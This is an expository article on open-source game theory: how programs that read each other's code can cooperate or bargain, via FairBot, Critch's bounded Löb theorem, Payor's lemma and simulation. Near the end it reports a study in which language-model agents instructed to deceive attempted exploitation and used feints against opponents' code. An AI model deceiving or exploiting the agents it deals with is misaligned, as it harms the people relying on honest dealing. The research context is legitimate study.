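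Some players can also cooperate without the rest. Suppose A, B and C have two options each, and only A and B share a ranking. A and B can then act as a single player with four options, while C still has two. But it isn't clear which coalition should form. Barasz and colleagues give the example of three programs dividing a prize that they lose unless a majority agrees on the split. If the prize is $300 and A and B agree to take $150 each, C can offer B $200 and keep $100. A can then make C a better offer, and so on. A shared ranking could keep A and B in their coalition, but only if their programmers gave them one that rules out C's offer.

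### Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can go straight or swerve. In StrivingForLegibility's mild version, both get 0 if they make the same choice. Otherwise the driver who goes straight gets 2 and the one who swerves gets 1.

The total payoff is 3 whichever driver swerves, so two programs that rank outcomes by total payoff are indifferent between two plans. If each breaks the tie in its owner's favour, the handshake fails. The suggested fallback doesn't help, because both plans are also Nash equilibria and each program may play its part of the one it prefers. Both drivers then go straight and get 0, though either could have guaranteed an average of 2/3 by going straight one time in three. A handshake with this fallback is therefore not unexploitable.

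There is also an equilibrium in which each driver independently goes straight two times in three (StrivingForLegibility reverses these odds). Each driver averages only 2/3 in this equilibrium, because they make the same choice five times in nine. To fix this, StrivingForLegibility proposes a shared random signal, like a traffic light, that picks which driver goes straight and which swerves. With even odds, each driver averages 1.5. Programs can produce such a signal with cryptographic commitments, which stop either side from changing its contribution after seeing the other's.

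If the light signals one driver to swerve and the other to go straight, the first has good reason to obey as long as the second does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a light that signals both players to cooperate gives neither a reason to do so. The handshake gives them one, because each player's cooperation depends on the other's. Programs that combine the light with the handshake can enforce any lottery over plans, provided both prefer that lottery to having no agreement, but they still have to agree on which lottery is fair.

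If they don't, StrivingForLegibility proposes a fallback that makes bullying unprofitable. Alice's program limits Bob's expected payoff to slightly less than he would get under the plan *she* considers fair. Within that limit, it gets Alice the highest expected payoff it can. Suppose she considers the even lottery fair and Bob's program always goes straight. If hers goes straight 30% of the time, Bob averages 1.4, which is less than the 1.5 he would average under the lottery. Alice averages 0.7, although she could get 1 by always swerving. She accepts this loss so that Bob has no reason to submit a bullying program.

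### Racing to commit

This deterrent works only if Bob takes Alice's program into account when he chooses his own. In a discussion on LessWrong, another writer objected that a program may have reason not to study its opponent at all, which a handshake requires it to do. If Alice's program learns that Bob's will certainly go straight, its best response is to swerve. Bob therefore gains by committing early, and Alice gains by committing before she learns what Bob has done, but if both commit to going straight, they crash.

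StrivingForLegibility replies that a program should be designed so that no information can harm it. Learning that Bob is committed to going straight doesn't force Alice's program to swerve. If her program is known to punish bullies and reward opponents who coordinate, opponents have reason to study it and little reason to race. The critic considered handshakes fairly promising in practice, but asked why Alice's idea of fairness should persuade Bob, who might commit to punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs too much from his own.

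Anthony DiGiovanni had made a similar objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). DiGiovanni accepts that conditional commitments solve problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players agree on a better outcome and only need a way to reach it. In a bargaining problem such as Chicken, the players want different outcomes. A policy of making fair demands and resisting unfair ones avoids conflict if nearly everyone adopts it, or if the other side responds to it in its own best interest. DiGiovanni doubts that either condition is assured. Alice refuses to let Bob's demands determine hers because she doesn't want him to exploit her, and Bob may refuse for the same reason.

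StrivingForLegibility also suggested in the LessWrong discussion that *updateless* programs would avoid commitment races. Such a program follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation. DiGiovanni argues that this prevents careless commitments but doesn't remove the conflict of interest. If both programs ignore what they know about each other's demands, they are back to playing ordinary Chicken, where each chooses without seeing the other's choice.

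In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni lets AI systems decide when to look at each other's commitments. One system may refuse to look until it can make a sophisticated commitment of its own, to show that the other can't influence it in the meantime. The model doesn't assume that the systems reach a program equilibrium or any other kind of equilibrium. The systems can also strategically use access to each other's code, which is assumed in the handshake.

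### Negotiating before the handshake

Two further posts by StrivingForLegibility, from 26 and 30 January 2024, deal with differing rankings by having the programs negotiate first. In the earlier post, a story, Alice's program simulates a negotiation between a copy of itself and a copy of Bob's. The copies propose joint commitments and the conditions for keeping them. The real programs then check those conditions and agree to the result.

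In the story, Alice's program treats an equal split as fair, while Bob's treats the equivalent of $48 out of $100 as her fair share. Each program limits the other's gain to match the limit on its own, minus a small penalty. Both end up with $47.98, so together they lose about 4% of the total by disagreeing. This assumes that Bob's program can work out which negotiation Alice's is simulating and will take part in it. It also assumes that nobody can gain by adding extra demands, which StrivingForLegibility stipulates without giving a protocol that achieves it.

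The later post links many such negotiations into a network, in which each agreement narrows the plans still open to the players. They might first rule out destructive conflict, then discuss trade. They could also offer several acceptable agreements at each stage, much as a web browser sends a server a list of encryption methods and the server picks one. The programs then need only one option in common, but they can still disagree about which one to choose.

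DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) study a more precise way to limit the damage, summarised in the LessWrong post *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. Each program has a default strategy and a set of outcomes it would accept instead if the defaults lead to a bad result. If the sets overlap, the programs move to an efficient outcome within the overlap, one where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. With suitably chosen sets, each player gets at least as much as in the efficient outcome that player likes least. In Chicken, this guarantees each player at least 1, which is better than a crash but worse than the 1.5 from a fair lottery.

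The players don't have to agree on what is fair, but they must know each other's payoffs and be able to make credible conditional commitments. Each must also believe that accepting more outcomes won't make the other less generous. The post originally argued that the other player would have no incentive to become less generous. After a reader, Lukas Finnveden, challenged this argument, one of the authors called it "pretty questionable" and proposed a fix, without much confidence that it would work. In July 2026 the authors toned down their claims about how plausible the assumptions are.

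## Could real software with limited computing power cooperate this way?

FairBot and PrudentBot, as defined so far, can search through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* gives two reasons to think real software could still cooperate by proof. One is that "fixed points for modal agents can be found in polynomial time", so a computer can quickly work out how modal agents treat each other. The other is that software already analyses other software. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a Cyber Grand Challenge in which programs had to find, exploit and patch security holes without human help. The winner, Mayhem, builds a formal model of a compiled program and traces the different paths its execution could take, a technique called symbolic execution. Mechanical Phish, the open-source system that came third, can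 also do this.

### What runs in polynomial time

The level-by-level method shows why the calculation is fast. As the levels go up, a boxed statement can switch from true to false but never back, because □*p* needs *p* to be true at every lower level. Once no boxed statement switches from one level to the next, none will switch again. So if the equations for a match contain ten different boxed statements, the result is settled by level 10.

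This method takes a few short formulas and calculates what players with unlimited proof search would do, without searching for proofs itself. That is enough to referee a tournament of modal agents, and Alice and Bob could use it themselves if the rules required them to submit formulas instead of code. But to apply it to ordinary source code, someone must first show that the code behaves as a particular formula describes. No method can do this for every program, for the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem.

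Mayhem follows a program's steps and doesn't need a formula. But if Alice's program follows Bob's step by step while Bob's does the same to hers, they are back to running each other forever. Löb's theorem avoids this regress by using the fact that Bob's program will cooperate if its search succeeds, without carrying out that search. Finding bugs is also easier than FairBot's task of finding a proof. A single bad path reveals a bug, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the program is safe.

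### Two FairBots with a limit

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives better support for the claim. Critch's bounded FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. Two such programs seem bound to defect, because each would wait for the other to cooperate first until both reached the limit. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none gave a valid argument that the two programs cooperate.

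The theorem needs two definitions. Let □ₙ*p* mean that *p* has a proof of at most *n* characters. (Critch counts characters because a proof of three lines could contain a line too long for any computer to store.) Let E(*n*) be the number of characters that the proof system needs, at most, to prove that a given proof of *n* characters exists. Then, for any statement *p*(*k*) about a number *k* and any computable limit *n* = *f*(*k*) that grows fast enough:

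**If the system proves □ₙ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for all *k*, then there is a threshold above which it proves *p*(*k*) for all *k*.**

"Fast enough" is a condition on *f* that Critch writes as *f*(*k*) ≻ E(O(lg *k*)). It means that for every constant *c*, *f*(*k*) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of E(*c* lg *k*), where lg *k* is roughly the number of binary digits in *k*. Critch expects E(*n*) to be at most proportional to *n* in a well-designed system, in which case *f*(*k*) only has to outgrow every multiple of lg *k*. The bounded FairBot's limit easily does so because it is *k* itself, and when *k* is one million, lg *k* is only about 20.

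The proof follows the argument for the ordinary theorem but keeps count of the characters:

1. Choose a smaller limit *g*(*k*) that outgrows lg *k*, but slowly enough that *f*(*k*) outgrows E(*g*(*k*)). Take a statement L(*k*) that the system can prove equivalent to "if L(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*)".
2. Suppose L(*k*) has such a proof. The system can confirm this in at most E(*g*(*k*)) characters, and the two proofs together yield *p*(*k*). The total length is about *g*(*k*) + E(*g*(*k*)), plus some multiple of lg *k* for writing out *k*. For large *k*, this is less than *f*(*k*).
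3. By the theorem's assumption, a proof of *p*(*k*) within *f*(*k*) characters implies *p*(*k*). So for all large *k* the system proves "if L(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*)", which is equivalent to L(*k*).
4. Steps 1 to 3 give a single proof that covers every large *k*, so its length is fixed. Applying it to a particular *k* adds only some multiple of lg *k* characters, and the result fits within *g*(*k*). L(*k*) therefore has a proof that is short enough, and *p*(*k*) follows.

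For the bounded FairBot, let *p*(*k*) be "two copies with limit *k* cooperate". The assumption holds because the code makes both copies cooperate if there is a proof within the limit that they will. They therefore cooperate once *k* is above the threshold. The proof doesn't have to spell out an endless chain of one program reasoning about the other, which people expect to exhaust the search.

Critch extends the result to programs that differ. A program is *G-fair* if it provably cooperates whenever its opponent's cooperation has a proof of at most *k* + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate once both their values of *k* are above some threshold, even if one value is far larger than the other.

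G(ℓ) must exceed 6*f*(2^ℓ), where *f* grows faster than E(O(lg *k*)) but more slowly than *k*. If E is proportional to proof length, *f*(*k*) = (lg *k*)² qualifies, and G(ℓ) must exceed 6ℓ². Against a program of 1,000 characters, that means allowing more than six million extra characters of proof. The theorem doesn't cover PrudentBot, because a proof that the opponent cooperates isn't enough to make PrudentBot cooperate.

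*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) specifies a concrete proof system for such programs and checks its results in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. It also determines the outcome of the match between DUPOC and CUPOD, the bounded versions of FairBot and RaifBot, which Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open.

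Their argument relies on a transposition, which here means swapping the moves C and D. It assumes that this swap turns every valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns DUPOC and CUPOD into each other. If both have the same limit, DUPOC therefore finds a proof that CUPOD cooperates exactly when CUPOD finds a proof that DUPOC defects. Neither search can succeed, because DUPOC would then cooperate even though CUPOD had proved that it defects. So DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, as in the version without limits. Duclaux and colleagues prove only that other outcomes depend on an open question about proof length.

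### The cost of searching

Critch proves that a threshold exists but doesn't calculate it. Limiting proof length also doesn't guarantee a practical search time. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 characters, so no computer could try them all.

The bounded FairBot can try promising proofs first without changing its choice, which depends only on whether a proof exists within the limit. A search that starts with Critch's own argument might succeed quickly against a familiar opponent. But the program has to rule out every proof within the limit before it can defect, and the search order doesn't help with that. If the programmer adds a time limit, the choice also depends on the search order, so an opponent has to reason about that order too.

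*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, formalises nine open-source programs in Lean, with hand-written proofs of how they play against each other. A player would have to find its own proofs during the game.

Another approach is to search for proofs that justify cooperating and proofs that justify defecting at the same time, and to act on whichever turns up first. *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 28 November 2026) reports a first attempt that cooperates with a copy of itself but runs forever against DefectBot. Five days later, *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) presented a version that does defect against DefectBot. It defects if it finds a proof that its opponent's defection has an earlier proof than its own defection does. This version still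 has no time limit, and it never stops if it finds neither kind of proof.

StrivingForLegibility acknowledges that finite computing power puts some proofs out of reach. But the main posts don't mention Critch's theorem, although it supports their claim better than the polynomial-time result does. *To Boldly Code*, the story about negotiating programs, simply gives Bob's program a powerful, fast verification tool. The story does include one realistic limit. The two programs can't exchange messages, so each has to find a joint plan on its own, and the plan can't require more computing than the weaker program has.

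The opening post of the sequence, which argues that no program can always choose rationally, doesn't discuss proof limits either. A comment under it endorses a looser standard, that an ideal decision rule should at least be *limit computable*. This means a program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, without necessarily knowing when it has. The unlimited FairBot meets this standard because it can answer "defect" until it finds a proof, then switch permanently to "cooperate". But while the answer is "defect", Alice can't tell whether it is final, and at some point she has to act.

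Another comment suggests that someone with far more computing power could predict a limited program well enough to exploit it. The bounded FairBot, like the unlimited version, is safe from this if its proof system is sound.

### Simulation that ends

StrivingForLegibility also writes that two programs that simulate each other "will loop forever". This is true if both always begin by simulating. But the ε-grounded FairBot, which Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019, doesn't loop forever against a copy of itself, because with probability ε it cooperates without running the simulation.

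Let ε be 0.05 and suppose Alice and Bob both submit this program. Alice's program stops immediately one time in twenty. Otherwise it runs Bob's, which also stops one time in twenty, and so on. On average the chain contains 1/0.05 = 20 runs, counting the first. The chance that it goes beyond 100 runs is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The last program in the chain cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so Alice's program cooperates, and Bob's does too for the same reason.

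Alice's program cooperates with DefectBot one time in twenty and loses $5 on average, so it isn't strictly unexploitable. Bob still has no reason to submit DefectBot, which would earn him an average of $10 instead of $100. A smaller ε reduces Alice's loss but lengthens the chain. At ε = 0.01, she loses $1 on average and the chain averages 100 runs.

With three players, the method can break down. If each program runs both of the others, every run starts 1.9 new ones on average at ε = 0.05, and the process ends only about 5% of the time. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by giving the programs a shared source of random numbers. Simulation also requires the opponent's code to finish. If Bob's program can run forever, Alice's program needs a time limit, and it may then defect against a program that is just slow.

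Duclaux and colleagues point out that a completed simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does. If both players can generate random numbers, simulation also takes much less computing power than searching through possible proofs.

### Payor's shorter route

The proof of cooperation itself can also be shorter. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* replaces Löb's theorem with Payor's lemma: if PA proves □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then PA proves *x*. The proof goes as follows:

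1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), which is true whatever *x* is.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), because PA can prove line 1 and reason about what follows from it.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, by assumption.
4. □*x* → *x*, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*), because PA has just proved line 4.
6. *x*, from lines 3 and 5.

To apply the lemma to a group, let *x* be "everyone cooperates". Each program cooperates if it can prove □*x* → *x*, which means "if there is a proof that we all cooperate, then we all do". If this conditional is provable, every program cooperates, which is the lemma's assumption. Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, the argument doesn't need the extra sentence L.

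Payor wanted a better model of choice than the Löbian one, in which a program cooperates because it has found a proof that the others will. In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), Payor first has Alice's program look for a proof of "if I cooperate, Bob's program cooperates". This can fail because her program might cooperate for reasons that Bob's can't verify. Payor therefore changes the condition to "if there is a *proof* that I cooperate, Bob's program cooperates". Payor then noticed that the same method can prove Löb's theorem, and wrote that "maybe these are more like Löb than I thought".

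On 18 July 2026, transhumanist_atom_understander announced on LessWrong that Payor's FairBot is equivalent to the original FairBot. The equivalence assumes that proofs can have any length. If their length is limited, one version might find a proof that is too long for the other.

Payor's constructions don't limit proof length, which Payor acknowledges is unrealistic. A commenter on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* claims that two bounded programs of this general kind cooperate if both limits are large enough, and otherwise both defect. Shorter proofs could help substantially, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length. Shrinking a proof from 900 characters to 300 would cut a blind search over 50 symbols from roughly 50⁹⁰⁰ candidates to 50³⁰⁰, which is still far too many to search.

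### Language models as readers of code

A language model can read an opponent's code and predict what the opponent will do, without proving anything. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this with 239 strategies from a public library for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model had to predict whether a given strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the strategies to find the correct answers. They also tested versions with uninformative class names and no comments ("masked"), and versions with every name scrambled ("obfuscated"). The table gives the accuracy of four of the twelve models.

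| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, asked to reason step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, asked to reason step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

Without instructions to reason step by step, Mistral Small got only 40.2% right on the original code. Scrambling the names had little effect on the best models, so they weren't relying mainly on the names. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

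The test is still easier than FairBot's task. The strategies face an opponent that always cooperates, so the model never has to predict a program that is also predicting it. The strategies also weren't written to mislead a reader. A prediction doesn't protect Alice the way a proof does. If a model misclassified 12% of defectors as cooperators, a program that relied on it would lose an average of $12 per match against a defector.

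Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs. Two agents running on Kimi K2 each submitted a Python program to play ten rounds of the dilemma, then read the opponent's code and wrote a new program, for ten submissions in all. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The researchers repeated each pairing ten times and also used a game about collecting coins on a grid. The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints, but they didn't substantially outperform their opponents in either game. The programs responded to each other by parsing code, so the experiment provides evidence about programs that read and adapt to code, but doesn't test cooperation by proof.

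### Neural networks

In these experiments, a language model writes a program that others can read. If the neural network makes the decision itself, the opponent can inspect only its parameters, which may be billions of numbers. The network's calculations are arithmetic, so PA can describe them, but the opponent can't read the decision rule from the parameters as it can from FairBot's few lines of code.

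In *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026), Todorov, Napel and Müller therefore let each player choose a list of parameters instead of a program. A function maps all the players' parameters to the probability that each player takes each action, so a player's behaviour can depend on the opponent's parameters without a search for proofs. Todorov and colleagues prove basic results about when equilibria exist, but the function that links one player's parameters to another's behaviour is part of the game's definition. A real network would still have to learn to infer an opponent's behaviour from its parameters.

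Often a program won't have access to its opponent's parameters at all. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing, based, for instance, on the opponent's answers to test questions. If Alice's program can't tell FairBot from DefectBot, a proof that FairBot would cooperate doesn't establish that her opponent will.
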